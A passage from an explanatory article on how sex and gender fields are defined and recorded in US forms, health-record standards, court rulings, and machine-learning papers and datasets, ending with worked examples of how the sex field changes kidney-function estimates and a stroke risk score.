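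The U.S. Web Design System's current pattern, *Sex*, tells designers not to include "prefer not to answer" and to consider instead whether they need the question at all. Its older pattern, *Gender identity and sex*, gave the same advice, in the same words, for its sex question. The older pattern offered the opt-out only for its gender identity question, so the opt-out disappeared when that question did.

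The older pattern's rationale was that gender identity matters more for addressing people respectfully, while sex matters for checking documents, for some statistics and for clinical care. It recommended free text because the vocabulary keeps changing. The order's stated rationale is that replacing sex with gender identity harms women, in particular by opening single-sex spaces to people who are male. That is a reason to keep a sex field and define it, but less clearly a reason to delete a separate question about gender identity that agencies had no duty to use.

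Many states allow an X on a birth certificate or driving licence, but someone who has one must now tick Male or Female on a federal form built to the pattern, or give up on the service. Most would probably tick a box, as in the clinic scenario that Scheuerman and colleagues tested.

The new label is also vaguer. Under the old pattern, a designer had to decide whether the question referred to the original birth certificate or to current legal documents, and users could read which in the hint beside the boxes. The current example has only "Please select your sex". A transgender woman with an amended passport may answer by the passport, by her birth certificate or by how she lives. The order's definition would settle which to use, but the sample form doesn't include it. Anyone training a model on the column will know that the agency meant biological sex, but not how transgender respondents understood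 the question.

Some agencies changed labels on data they already held. Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim, writing in *The Lancet* in 2025, examined 232 federal health datasets that agencies had modified in the first weeks of the new administration. About half had substantial wording changes, nearly all from "gender" to "sex", and few carried a note of the change. The people in those datasets, or clerks answering for them, had responded under the old label. The new label presents their answers as statements about sex, whatever they meant. It also lets a male/female column pass the label check that Deb and colleagues use to find conflation.

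### Health records, with more fields and then fewer

Hospitals have a stronger reason than websites to record facts about people's bodies, but a single-letter code records them poorly. Lau, Antonio and colleagues (2020), in *An Environmental Scan of Sex and Gender in Electronic Health Records*, compared public descriptions of 52 databases and 55 data standards. In Canadian systems they found 21 different lists of answers for sex and 22 for gender. The code U could mean unknown, undifferentiated or undetermined. Anyone who merges columns that use U in these different ways will group patients whose sex was not recorded with infants whose anatomy doctors could not classify. Some lists defined "other" to include transsexual people and "hermaphrodites", an outdated word for intersex people.

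Gender Harmony, a project HL7 began in May 2019, is the main attempt to fix how medical record standards handle sex and gender. The older standards had a single field, first called "Sex" and later "Administrative Sex". A successor standard turned it into "Administrative Gender", whose stated purpose was bed assignment. According to HL7, many hospital systems still treated this field as the only information about sex that anyone needed. Imaging machines have a mandatory field for the patient's sex, which is used to estimate radiation dose. If a technician changes it to get the estimate right, it can conflict with the hospital's administrative record.

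The project's members met weekly for two years and settled on five separate items. Only the patient can supply gender identity, so a newborn has none. "Recorded sex or gender" holds a letter and the document it came from. "Sex parameter for clinical use", which the first version called "sex for clinical use", applies to a particular test or treatment and may differ between tests for the same person. The other two are the name to use and the patient's pronouns. Each item can have more than one dated entry.

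Ben, the trans man in Barnes's example, shows why the third of these might be worth the trouble. His record could give "male" for a blood test whose normal range depends on testosterone, and "female" for screening that depends on having a cervix. The old system gives him a single letter, which is wrong for one of these purposes. Lau and colleagues note that record software often rejects pregnancy tests, prostate screening and similar tests when a transgender patient's recorded sex doesn't match the expected value.

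HL7 had earlier made a smaller change, adding the code X to the administrative sex field as a deliberate stopgap because some American states had begun to require a nonbinary category in reports. It did this at the same meeting that launched Gender Harmony. An X records that someone is neither M nor F in some official sense, but a doctor choosing a drug dose can't learn anything about the patient's body from it. Replacing an M or F with an X could even remove useful information from the input to a model that predicts a drug's effect.

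Collecting the five items adds work for staff and can compromise patients' privacy. A record that lists both F from a birth certificate and the identity "man" reveals to anyone who can open it that the patient is transgender. HL7 (2023) calls privacy vital but leaves it outside the scope of its guide. The guide is advisory, so no hospital has to follow it.

American regulators could have supplied the compulsion. The federal government certifies health-record software, and *Patient demographics and observations* (2024), the text of one of its certification rules, required products to let staff record sex, sex parameter for clinical use, gender identity, name to use and pronouns. It didn't require hospitals to fill them in. After the executive order, the government retreated in stages:

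- In March 2025 the office in charge stopped enforcing the gender identity and expanded sex requirements for 12 months, according to Drummond Group's *What ONC’s 2025 Enforcement Discretion Means for Health IT Developers*.
- In June 2025 it revised the national list of data that certified systems must be able to exchange. The version history of *USCDI Version 3.1* (2025) records that the office removed or updated the items on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity to comply with the order.
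- At the end of 2025 it proposed to make the retreat permanent. The proposed rule, called HTI-5, would drop the added fields, as Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy* reports, and would adopt the revised list, according to AHIMA's *HTI-5 Summary FAQ* (2025), a guide from an association of health-records professionals.

The proposal is part of a wider deregulation that would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, so it can be defended as a way to save software makers money. It is hardest to defend on the sex parameter, which it would remove along with the pronouns. Supporters of a strict sex field usually say that medicine depends on it, and this parameter was meant to give clinicians the right sex-related value for each test.

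Software makers may keep the fields, and hospitals that value them probably will, but use would be uneven. Even at Rush, the Chicago hospital known for its care of LGBTQ patients, staff mostly left the gender identity field empty while federal policy encouraged its use. If less interested hospitals now switch the field off, the gender identity data left for training will come from places like Rush. Models could then be tested on transgender patients only where doctors already treat them well, so their results might look better than they would elsewhere. HTI-5 would also end the "model card" requirement that software makers disclose facts about how their predictive tools were built, which would make it harder for buyers to learn which sex or gender field a tool uses.

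The Gender Harmony standard remains active outside the United States. The Australian Digital Health Agency's register entry, *HL7 Cross Paradigm Implementation Guide* (2025), lists it as an active standard. IHE, which coordinates how health systems use such standards, completed an update of its record-exchange rules in July 2025, as documented in its *HL7 Gender Harmony Transaction Updates* (2024). Researchers who combine American and Australian records may soon have to match a single letter in an American record with several dated entries in an Australian one.

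### A rail ticket and a review of statistics

European judges have also considered whether a company needs the field at all. SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an association that campaigns against discrimination, complained under EU data protection law, whose principle of data minimisation allows organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a purpose. On 9 January 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a customer's title is not indispensable to selling a train ticket. The company wanted titles so that it could address customers personally, but the court said it could use a neutral greeting.

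The court also considered a better argument, that some night trains have carriages reserved for one gender. It accepted that this might justify asking the question of passengers who book those carriages, but not of everyone. It also said that customers' interests can outweigh a company's, particularly where there is a risk of discrimination based on gender identity. Under the same reasoning, the question would probably be removed from the swimming pool report in Waldman's state forms but kept on the HIV form.

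When a company stops asking people to choose between two titles, such as Mr. and Ms., a future training set will not include that column or the wrong answers from people for whom neither title was right. But, as with any form that omits the question, the company can no longer easily check for bias against women.

The British government received nearly the opposite advice two months later. In an independent review published in March 2025, the sociologist Alice Sullivan concluded that public bodies had lost reliable data on sex by replacing it with gender or by merging the two. She recommended that they ask for biological sex by default and, where gender identity is needed, ask about it in a separate question. She also wanted the National Health Service to stop changing the gender marker on patients' records. A trans man re-registered as male may not get an automatic invitation to cervical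 screening.

Sullivan argues for recording sex for the sake of comparability as well as care. A pay gap or crime rate measured by sex in 2005 is not quite comparable with one measured by self-described gender in 2025, and in small groups, such as women convicted of violent offences, reclassifying a few people can shift the figure. A model trained on data from both periods would treat the two measures as one. A consistent sex field would remove that problem if people answered it as intended, but the English census suggests that they may not.

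Defenders of data minimisation object that collecting sex by default would make agencies justify leaving the question out rather than justify asking it. Transgender people also object that a compulsory record of birth sex exposes them whenever it doesn't match their name or appearance. The review and Gender Harmony agree that sex and gender identity belong in separate fields, but disagree on whether a patient's sex is one fixed value or can vary from test to test. American federal policy differs from both by keeping the sex field and removing the gender identity field.

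## What reviews of papers, datasets and tools find

Form designers and software engineers have usually decided which sex or gender values a dataset can hold before a researcher downloads it. The researcher can still explain what the sex or gender column means, look for people it leaves out, and test a model separately on women and men. Several teams have measured how often researchers do this, some by reading large numbers of papers and others by examining datasets and tools directly.

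### Fifty-eight papers about faces

Several later reviews borrow from Keyes, whose 2018 study covered automatic gender recognition from faces. Keyes searched the entire archives of seven highly cited pattern recognition journals and conferences and found 58 relevant papers, dating from 1995 to 2017. Gender recognition was the main subject of 28 papers, and the other 30 used it to test a more general method. The table gives the percentage of papers that relied on each assumption.

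| Papers | Binary | Immutable | Physiological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on gender (28) | 92.9 | 71.4 | 82.1 |
| Other (30) | 96.7 | 73.3 | 40 |
| All (58) | 94.8 | 72.4 | 60.3 |

Keyes counted papers as treating gender as binary whether the assumption was explicit or implicit. Some researchers wrote that classifying gender is a binary problem, while others only described their labels as male and female, without mentioning that this might leave anything out.

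Few researchers discussed whether gender can change, so Keyes often had to infer from passing remarks that they assumed it cannot. One team, looking at a face tagged "female", wrote "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes counted the paper as making this assumption because the team had not considered that the person might be transgender. Another team listed gender with age and race as "biological traits", which Keyes took to mean that people cannot change any of them. To identify papers that assumed gender is physiological, Keyes looked for references to physical features, such as the mouth or the area around the eyes, as the way to tell men from women.

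The 94.8 percent is the most reliable of these numbers, since anyone can check whether a paper uses two labels. The 72.4 percent is less certain. The remark about the wig is one team's explanation of one photograph, and face-classification software processes each picture separately, so it could label the same person differently before and after transition. The figure for physiology is probably too low. Papers about general methods contained little about gender, and a paper that never mentioned bodies did not count as physiological, although one that never mentioned other genders did count as binary.

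Keyes also read 12 papers, all from 2014 or later, by researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology. Most of these researchers had run a commercial gender recognition product on social media profile pictures. None described the product's model of gender or mentioned its limits, although many listed other limitations. One study cited the product's confidence scores, which averaged 95 percent, as a sign of reliability. But a confidence score only measures how clearly a face falls on one side of the software's dividing line between male and female, so a nonbinary person's face can also get a high score.

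Another team compared the software's output with what people wrote about themselves on Twitter. The output matched the profiles of 82 percent of 2,433 users who used words such as "mom" or "wife", and 86 percent of 2,033 who used words such as "dad" or "guy". It did not match for about one user in six, although some of the pictures may have shown a child or a pet.

### Language, speech and search

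*Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) reviews 176 papers on gender bias in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text and speech. Of the first 126 papers, collected in 2020, 69 did not define gender. Readers could infer what the researchers meant by gender from the method in 62 of those papers, but not in the other seven. The review counted 118 of the 126 papers as binary, meaning that they treated gender as two categories. The 118 include all 62 papers whose meaning could be inferred and none of the other seven, because it was unclear how many genders those researchers had in mind.

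Language researchers rarely have form data, so those in the first round mostly identified gender from pronouns (34 papers), lists of gendered words (31), pairs of words that differ only in gender (26) or first names (21). A pronoun shows how a writer referred to someone, which is closer to perceived gender than to identity. Devinney and colleagues found that researchers consistently conflated gender in language with gender as a social category.

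In the second round, a random sample of 50 papers from 2020 and 2021, the share that treated gender as binary fell from 94 to 82 percent. Nine papers were open to more than two genders, at least in theory, but more than half of them had problems in practice, such as having few nonbinary participants. The sampling method may account for some of the change, since the first round drew mainly on the bibliography of an earlier survey and the second on a keyword search. The share of papers that left gender undefined but inferable hardly changed (49 percent, then 48).

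Dayanık and Padó wrote that they used two gender labels "to be compatible with existing datasets" and that nobody should take this as a rejection of nonbinary gender. Devinney and colleagues reply that it is a rejection whatever the motive. That seems too strong as a description of what Dayanık and Padó believe, but the effect on the next researcher is the same, because their results become another set to be compatible with. The Utah officials whose Medicaid software accepted only two values faced a similar constraint, though researchers can more easily choose other data.

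*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) describes a split in research that helps to keep the gender binary in place. Most work on gender bias compares cisgender women with cisgender men, while work on bias against transgender and nonbinary people is classed as LGBTQIA+ research. Someone who reads only the work on gender bias may therefore never encounter a third category.

Speech researchers define their terms even less often. For *Beyond the Binary* (2024), Sanchez, Ross and Markl read 107 papers on sex or gender published between 2013 and 2023 at Interspeech, a large annual conference on speech technology. Of these, 79 gave no definition, 16 gave a partial one, and 86 did not separate sex from gender. One group wrote that the length of the vocal tract "depends on the speaker's gender". Another described its subjects as "34 male, 35 female, 17 transgender", which treats transgender people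 as separate from men and women.

The confusion matters more here than in many fields. Going through puberty with testosterone tends to lengthen and thicken the vocal cords and lower the voice. Most cisgender men, some transgender women, many transgender men and many nonbinary people have gone through it. A researcher who wants to explain pitch therefore needs to know about hormones, which neither a sex field nor a gender field records. Sanchez and colleagues found more definitions in 2023, but most papers that year still had none.

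*Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on search engines and recommender systems. Of 598 papers from 2017 to 2021 that mentioned gender-related words, 73 used gender as a variable, and 62 of those treated it as binary without comment. The other 11 either added a category such as "unisex" or acknowledged that two values were too few. None of the 73 had a category for nonbinary people.

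In 53 of the 73 papers, the labels came from people describing their own gender, either directly or in a dataset where the researchers could assume they had. Pinney and colleagues consider self-description the most ethical way to collect gender, and it avoids guessing from faces or names, but they note that many of the forms offer only two answers.

The table sets the reviews side by side, in percentages.

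| Review | Papers | Treated gender as binary | Gave no definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyes, face recognition | 58 | 95 | Not counted |
| Devinney and colleagues, first round | 126 | 94 | 55 |
| Devinney and colleagues, second round | 50 | 82 | 52 |
| Sanchez and colleagues, speech | 107 | 86 | 74 |
| Pinney and colleagues, search | 73 | 85 | Not counted |

The differences between rows partly reflect different classification rules. Pinney and colleagues didn't count a paper as binary if its authors acknowledged that gender has more than two values, even if they then used only two. Devinney and colleagues classified papers by the method used. Under their rule, the share of search papers classified as binary would be a few percentage points higher.

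### Who takes part in studies

A researcher can define gender well and still recruit mostly men. In *Diagnosing bias in the gender representation of HCI research participants*, Offenwanger and colleagues reviewed 1,147 papers presented between 1981 and 2020 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They warned that skewed samples can undermine a study's findings and make new technology dangerous for the people it leaves out. According to *A Systematic Review of Participant Gender*, a similar review of research on robots, they found that women were underrepresented throughout the period, and that their numbers fell steadily in studies that recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Nonbinary participants were either invisible or appeared as "other".

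Crowdwork marketplaces may contribute to the invisibility of nonbinary participants. Sanchez and colleagues report that Mechanical Turk and Prolific both make workers choose male or female. They add that Prolific requires this answer to match an official document but also lets workers give a gender identity. A researcher who imports only the platform's sex column will find no nonbinary participants, however many took part.

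### Medical papers

The medical review is smaller and less systematic. Albert and Delano chose 28 papers from 2016 onwards that applied machine learning to adults' health records, which they found by searching Google Scholar and following references. They give no percentages, but report that almost all the papers used a male/female variable and few tested performance by sex or gender. An earlier version of their article adds that they could find no paper explaining how the hospital had collected its sex data or what the data meant. A hand-picked sample can't establish a rate for the field, but since none of its papers included such a basic explanation, it is probably rare elsewhere too.

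Besides conflation, Albert and Delano describe what they call "sex obsession", the belief that sex assigned at birth is the relevant variable for almost any question about sex or gender. For example, the US Veterans Health Administration gave patients flyers about the clinical importance of birth sex and discouraged transgender patients from changing it in their records. It had a separate gender identity field mainly so that staff could address patients respectfully. Albert and Delano accept that birth sex is a convenient default for most cisgender people, but they object to using it in place of things a hospital could record directly, such as hormone levels and which organs a patient has. This substitution fails most often for transgender patients.

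Gender essentialism also appears in research that tries to go beyond sex. Pelletier and colleagues scored how masculine or feminine heart patients' lives were, but chose the score's components by how well they predicted recorded sex. A transgender man whose life was typical of men would then have counted as a prediction error. Albert and Delano found sex data with more than two values only in HIV research. One such dataset, from a Boston clinic that specialises in LGBTQ care, offered male, female and transgender, so a transgender woman had to choose between "female" and "transgender" even though both were true.

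*Sex in the medical machine* extends the argument to algorithms that researchers build separately for each sex. Its three examples come from research on Alzheimer's disease, where social conditions also affect who falls ill. It argues that readers tend to treat sex as a self-evident cause of differences between women and men, even when the builders claim only to predict, not to explain. Testing one model on women and men separately carries less of that risk, because a gap in accuracy is a fact about the model. But a reader could still attribute the gap to biology when the real cause was, say, a shortage of women in the training data.

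Researchers who would rather use gender identity often find that it was not recorded. *When algorithms infer gender* cites a study of 1.5 million adult patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the United States. Every patient had a legal sex on record, but only 20 percent had a gender identity or a sex assigned at birth. In Ontario, doctors had documented gender identity for 0.8 percent of nearly 400,000 primary care patients. At Rush, the Chicago hospital, a quarter of patients had an entry, which is high by comparison.

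### What a count of papers can show about harm

Counting papers is an easy way to establish what is normal in a field, and others can check the count because the texts are public. But reading the papers involves judgement. Keyes worked alone, and so did Pinney, who discussed hard cases with colleagues but had no second reader to compare judgements with.

A count of this kind also measures wording, which can improve while the software stays the same. In their second round, Devinney and colleagues found more papers that acknowledged gender as complicated, but very few that acted on it. If two teams trained identical models on the same male/female labels, the team that added a sentence about nonbinary people would look better in some reviews. Conversely, a paper that treats gender as binary may harm nobody if its method was only ever run on one set of photographs.

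The percentages alone therefore don't establish Keyes's claim that gender recognition is dangerous. Some of the research papers proposed using cameras to control access to toilets and alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walked in. Keyes reasons that software that sorts people into two genders by their bodies will misclassify transgender people more than others, and that the operator may refuse them entry or call the police. The percentages support the premise about how the software works, but whether anyone is harmed depends on who installs it, and Keyes noted in 2018 that many commercial applications were little more than prototypes.

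Keyes also answers the objection that every algorithm makes mistakes and transgender people are a small part of the population. Keyes writes that when errors fall mostly on one group, that is discrimination, and that transgender people already face such errors everywhere else. Finding out whether errors do fall mostly on one group requires measuring them for each group, using data that includes that group.

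### Empty categories in speech data

Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, examined six English-language collections of recordings that developers are likely to use to check whether speech technology works equally well for different people. The speakers in all six had stated their own gender. The share who were identifiably transgender or nonbinary ranged from 0 to 1.4 percent. (Sheppard and colleagues work at Meta, which made two of the six.)

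The largest dataset, Common Voice, has 94,911 speakers, and anyone with a microphone can contribute. It offers the labels "transgender" and "non-binary", but no speaker has either. If transgender people contributed in proportion to their share of the adult population, about 1 in 200, there would be roughly 475. Some transgender contributors are probably in the data under another label, because Common Voice allows only one answer and many transgender people pick male or female from a single list. Others may have chosen not to contribute or left the question blank, since a voice is hard to anonymise and the dataset is public.

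According to Sanchez and colleagues, the 2021 English release of Common Voice allowed only "male" and "female", and the longer list was in place by early 2024. Sheppard and colleagues mention a study of an intermediate release that found between 8 and 86 speakers labelled "other", depending on the language. These speakers may have lost their label when the options changed. The zero count means that nobody can use Common Voice's labels to test speech recognition on transgender or nonbinary speakers, but it doesn't show that none of them recorded their voices.

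Fairspeech, one of Meta's two datasets, excludes recordings from nonbinary speakers. Its makers had some, but too few, and wrote that "we chose to not include them, to not show skewed results". An error rate based on a handful of speakers is mostly noise, but they could have left the group out of the results table and kept the recordings in the dataset, so that researchers could pool them with recordings from elsewhere.

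Meta's other dataset, the second version of Casual Conversations, has the highest share of transgender and nonbinary speakers of the six, at 1.44 percent of about 5,567. That is nearly three times the usual estimate for transgender adults, though the dataset's figure includes nonbinary people. But it is only about 80 people, divided among transgender men, transgender women and nonbinary speakers. Sheppard and colleagues judge this too few to measure differences in performance reliably.

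### Two hundred million people with a perceived gender

LAION-400M is a collection of 400 million captioned web images, which developers use to train models that recognise or generate pictures. It had no labels for the people in the images, so nobody knew its gender mix. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to detect about 277 million people and label about 200 million of them by perceived gender.

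Girrbach and colleagues dropped the other 77 million mainly because they appeared too small. When a person takes up fewer than 30 pixels on a side, software's gender labels no longer reliably match those of human annotators. To label gender, the team first had three general-purpose AI models sort a sample of 3 million people into "female", "male", "mixed" (several people of different genders in the frame) and "unclear" (no visible person or no gender cues). They kept 100,000 images, nearly all given the same label by all three models, and used most of them to train a classifier, which then labelled everyone.

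The four labels include only two genders. Girrbach and colleagues concede that the categories are not exhaustive and that assigning identities to people is ethically fraught. They justify the labels as a way to find bias in a dataset that developers already use, and they release them only on request. Their defence is good for this purpose. Perceived gender is the right thing to measure because a model that learns from pictures and captions has no information about how the people in them identify. The labels also made it possible to find that men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected.

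The classifier scored 97.2 percent on images it had not seen in training, but those images came from the set on which the AI models had agreed, which left out most of the hard cases. On two outside datasets it scored 95 and 90 percent. Two people also checked 648 images. They never labeled someone male whom the software had labeled female, or the reverse, but they sometimes chose "unclear" where the software had assigned a gender, for example from the clothes of someone who was mostly hidden. An androgynous person in LAION-400M is therefore labeled male, female or, like a blurred figure, "unclear", so the totals can't show how many such people there are.

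### Heart scans

Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, looked at six public datasets of heart ultrasound scans and found examples of all three meanings of "unspecified gender". CAMUS reports no demographic data. EchoNet-Dynamic reports a male/female split but does not make clear whether this refers to sex or gender. Unity has no recorded sex for 276 of its 2,256 patients. Every dataset that reports sex uses two values.

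Most datasets in which Feeney and colleagues could count patients by sex were close to evenly balanced. The exceptions were TMED-2, from a Boston hospital, with 42 percent women, and the part of EchoNet-LVH from a Los Angeles hospital, where women made up 38 percent of one group of patients and 31 percent of another. Earlier releases of the TMED-2 data had left out patients' sex, and Feeney and colleagues got it from hospital records after an ethics review.

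Nobody had previously reported how well a model trained on any of these datasets worked for women and men separately. Feeney and colleagues did so for a published model that detects a narrowed heart valve. Its average accuracy, weighted so that each stage of the disease counts equally, was 80.5 percent for women and 69.8 percent for men, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap widely (62 to 94 percent for women and 50 to 84 for men). The model did much better on women in one of the three test sets and slightly worse in another. With about 50 women and 70 men in each test, Feeney and colleagues could not establish whether the model works equally well for both. That comparison requires datasets that report patients' sex and include enough women and men.

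### Eighty-four medical calculators

Doctors also use much simpler tools, which calculate a risk or a dose from a few facts about a patient. Deb and colleagues reviewed all 821 tools listed in May 2025 on MDCalc, a website that millions of clinicians use, and found 84 that ask about sex or gender. Of these, 69 label the question "sex" and 15 label it "gender". The answers offered are male and female in 83 of them, and man and woman in the other, which asks for sex.

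Sixteen tools failed the test for conflation, which compares a question's label with its answers. They were the 15 "gender" tools and the one whose answers were man and woman. The other 68 passed, but MDCalc's label does not show what the original researchers recorded, so Deb and colleagues also checked the papers in which the tools first appeared. Of the 70 papers that explicitly mentioned sex or gender, 18 conflated the two.

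Deb and colleagues list the tools that failed each check, and only nine tools are on both lists. Another nine come from papers that conflated sex and gender but have a consistent label on MDCalc. One of them is CHA2DS2-VASc, a widely used stroke risk score. Its source paper had a "gender" variable with the values male and female. MDCalc calls this variable "sex", much as American agencies relabelled their datasets.

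In 55 of the 70 papers, researchers took sex or gender from health records, and in only 13 did patients report it themselves. Most of these calculators therefore depend on the kind of front-desk entry that nobody in Albert and Delano's sample had explained. Deb and colleagues rated 28 of the 84 tools as having a high potential impact on patients and 43 as having a medium one. These ratings reflect how much a tool matters in practice. Deb and colleagues did not test whether a different answer to the sex question would change a patient's treatment.

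### A blood-pressure model without separate results for women

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A Multidimensional Data-Driven Hybrid Transformer Framework for Non-invasive Continuous Blood Pressure Prediction*, built a model that estimates blood pressure without a cuff from heart and pulse signals, age and weight. The data came from an older version of MIMIC, the hospital dataset. Following published guidelines on reporting sex and gender, Ma and colleagues explain that the source has only an M/F field and no gender identities, so they report sex and draw no conclusions about gender. They also state that they did not evaluate the model separately by sex, and that readers should not assume it works equally well for both.

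This paper would score well in a review like the one by Sanchez and colleagues, because it defines its variable and doesn't confuse sex with gender, but its readers still can't tell whether the model works for women.

Ma and colleagues dropped the M/F column from their modelling table. To count men and women afterwards, they had to match each row to its patient by age and weight, and in 731 cases by exact blood-pressure values. They used the matches only to describe the patients, but could also have used them to compare the model's errors for men and women.

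Ma and colleagues began with 115 men and 88 women. They removed recordings without usable signals or blood-pressure values, which excluded 10 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women, leaving 104 men and 62 women. They note that they applied no criteria based on sex, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and they do not explain why women's recordings failed more often. The remaining women also contributed fewer readings each, about 160 on average against 420 for the men. Overall, 81 percent of the readings came from men.

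With that mix, the overall result depends mostly on the men. On the test data, 94.4 percent of the model's estimates of systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) were within 10 units of the true value. If the test data had the same balance of men and women as the full dataset, the model could have reached that figure with 97 percent of its estimates for men within 10 units and only 83 percent of those for women.

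## How a sex field changes a calculated result

Anyone with a pocket calculator can check how much the answer to the sex question changes a patient's result in two widely used medical formulas.

### Kidney function with "male" and with "female"

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter out of the blood each minute. Measuring it directly takes hours and several blood samples, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. Women have less muscle on average, so they produce less creatinine. The same creatinine level therefore suggests worse kidney function in a woman than in a man.

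NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, from the US government's institute for kidney research, gives the current American formula, the 2021 CKD-EPI creatinine equation. For a creatinine level S above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it comes down to two lines, in which ^ means "to the power of":

- Male: estimated GFR = 142 × (S / 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age
- Female: estimated GFR = 142 × (S / 0.7)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age × 1.012

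A 50-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.2 gets these results:

- Male: 142 × 0.708 × 0.733 ≈ 74
- Female: 142 × 0.524 × 0.733 × 1.012 ≈ 55

At these creatinine levels, entering "female" gives a result 25 percent lower than entering "male" at any age. Most of this difference comes from the 0.9 and the 0.7. The 1.012 at the end changes the result by only about 1 percent.

Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from a GFR that stays below 60. Changing the sex field from M to F lowers almost every result between 60 and 80 to below 60. For a 50-year-old, those results correspond to creatinine levels of about 1.12 to 1.42 mg/dL.

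Under KDIGO's international *Clinical Practice Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024), laboratories should flag any result below 60 as low, but doctors should not diagnose the disease from one low result without evidence that the problem has lasted at least three months. This requirement helps prevent a diagnosis based on a temporary dip, but not one based on a wrong letter in the sex field, because a repeat test with the same letter will contain the same error.

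The sex field can also affect eligibility for disability benefits. The National Academies' *Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024), a chapter written for the US Social Security Administration, explains that an estimated GFR of 20 or less, together with certain complications, is one of the laboratory findings that can support a claim. The agency does not specify which equation to use. A 50-year-old with a creatinine level of 3.2 has an estimated GFR of 23 as a man and 17 as a woman.

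### Which value suits a patient on hormones

Suppose the 50-year-old is a trans man who takes testosterone, like Ben in Barnes's example. The National Academies found that the groups used to derive the CKD-EPI equations did not explicitly include transgender people, so the formula alone does not determine whether to use the male or female line for him.

Testosterone builds muscle, which raises creatinine even if kidney function stays the same. Van Eeghen, Pyle and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling mechanisms underlying kidney function changes during sex hormone therapy*, measured GFR directly in 44 transgender people before they started hormones and again three months later. The 21 who took testosterone gained about 10 percent in fat-free mass, but their GFR did not change significantly. In the 23 who took estrogen, GFR rose by 3.6 percent. Changing a trans man's record from F to M can immediately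 raise his estimated GFR by a third. The participants were 40 or younger and none had kidney disease, so the results may not apply to older patients or those who are already ill.

*Effects of gender affirming hormone therapy with testosterone on renal function* (Tienforti, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2025) combined three studies that estimated GFR from creatinine. After a year on testosterone, the average estimate had fallen by 17 points with "female" in the formula and by 0.6 with "male". Another blood marker of kidney function did not change, and Tienforti and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to increased muscle. The 0.6 looks too small, because a rise in creatinine large enough to cut the "female" estimate by 17 points should also cut the "male" one by about 5. The figure would make more sense if some of the comparisons used "female" before treatment and "male" afterwards.

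The most direct evidence comes from *Glomerular filtration rate estimation in transgender and gender-diverse adults* (Turino Miranda, Dumanski and colleagues, 2024), which compared measured GFR in 24 healthy people on hormones with estimates based on sex assigned at birth and on gender identity. Sex assigned at birth generally worked better for the 10 people on testosterone, and gender identity worked better for the 14 transgender women, so "female" was usually the better value in both groups. Applying the formula to the group medians shows the same pattern. For the testosterone group (age 23, creatinine 0.9), it gives 92 with "female" and 123 with "male", compared with a measured GFR of 91. For the transgender women (age 29, creatinine 0.8), it gives 102 with "female" and 123 with "male", compared with a measured GFR of 99.

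Using "female" for every transgender patient would be premature. "Female" always gives the lower estimate, so it will seem more accurate whenever measured values are low for any reason. The study also had no cisgender group for comparison. In the study by van Eeghen and colleagues, people assigned male at birth had a median measured GFR of only 85 before taking any hormones. Three of the 10 people on testosterone in the Turino Miranda study were nonbinary, and the formula has no option for nonbinary people.

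Tienforti and colleagues describe two rules that others have proposed. The first averages the two estimates, which gives the 50-year-old 64, just above the threshold. The second uses the patient's gender identity after six months on hormones. The second rule supposedly has better support for transgender men, but Turino Miranda and colleagues found it worse in that group. Nobody has validated a formula for transgender patients.

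### A second blood marker

Cells throughout the body produce the protein cystatin C, and its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. If the 50-year-old's cystatin C is 1.0 milligrams per litre, the NIDDK equations give the following results.

| Markers used | Male | Female | Female result is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 74 | 55 | 25% |
| Creatinine and cystatin C | 80 | 67 | 16% |
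| Cystatin C | 81 | 75 | 7% |

Once cystatin C is included, the patient's result is above 60 with either letter. If the cystatin C level were 1.2, however, the combined equation would give 69 for M and 58 for F, so the letter would again determine whether the result was above 60. A European equation based on cystatin C does not use sex, but the National Academies report that American laboratories have not widely adopted it.

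Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, tested several equations on 1,167 adults in England with moderate kidney disease. The combined CKD-EPI equation came within 30 percent of the measured GFR for 94.9 percent of patients, compared with 88.0 percent for the 2021 creatinine equation. Lamb and colleagues calculate that if an equation does this for 90 percent of patients, a patient whose true rate is 59 will get an estimate between 41 and 77 nine times out of ten. Both of the 50-year-old's results, 55 and 74, are inside that range. The wrong letter in the sex field adds to this uncertainty and always shifts the result in the same direction.

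Cystatin C costs about £3.80 per test in England, against £0.43 for creatinine, and results can vary by manufacturer. Hormone treatment may also skew the results. The National Academies cite a study in which estimates based on cystatin C rose by about 7 points in the first year on estrogen and fell by about 6 on testosterone. Some of that may reflect a real change in kidney function. KDIGO suggests using both markers for people taking steroid hormones, and advises measuring GFR directly if a treatment decision needs a more accurate figure.

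### A blank that counts as a man

The stroke score CHA2DS2-VASc helps doctors decide which people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, should take anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots). Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease and being 65 to 74 years old add one point each. A previous stroke and being 75 or older add two points each. Being female adds one point.

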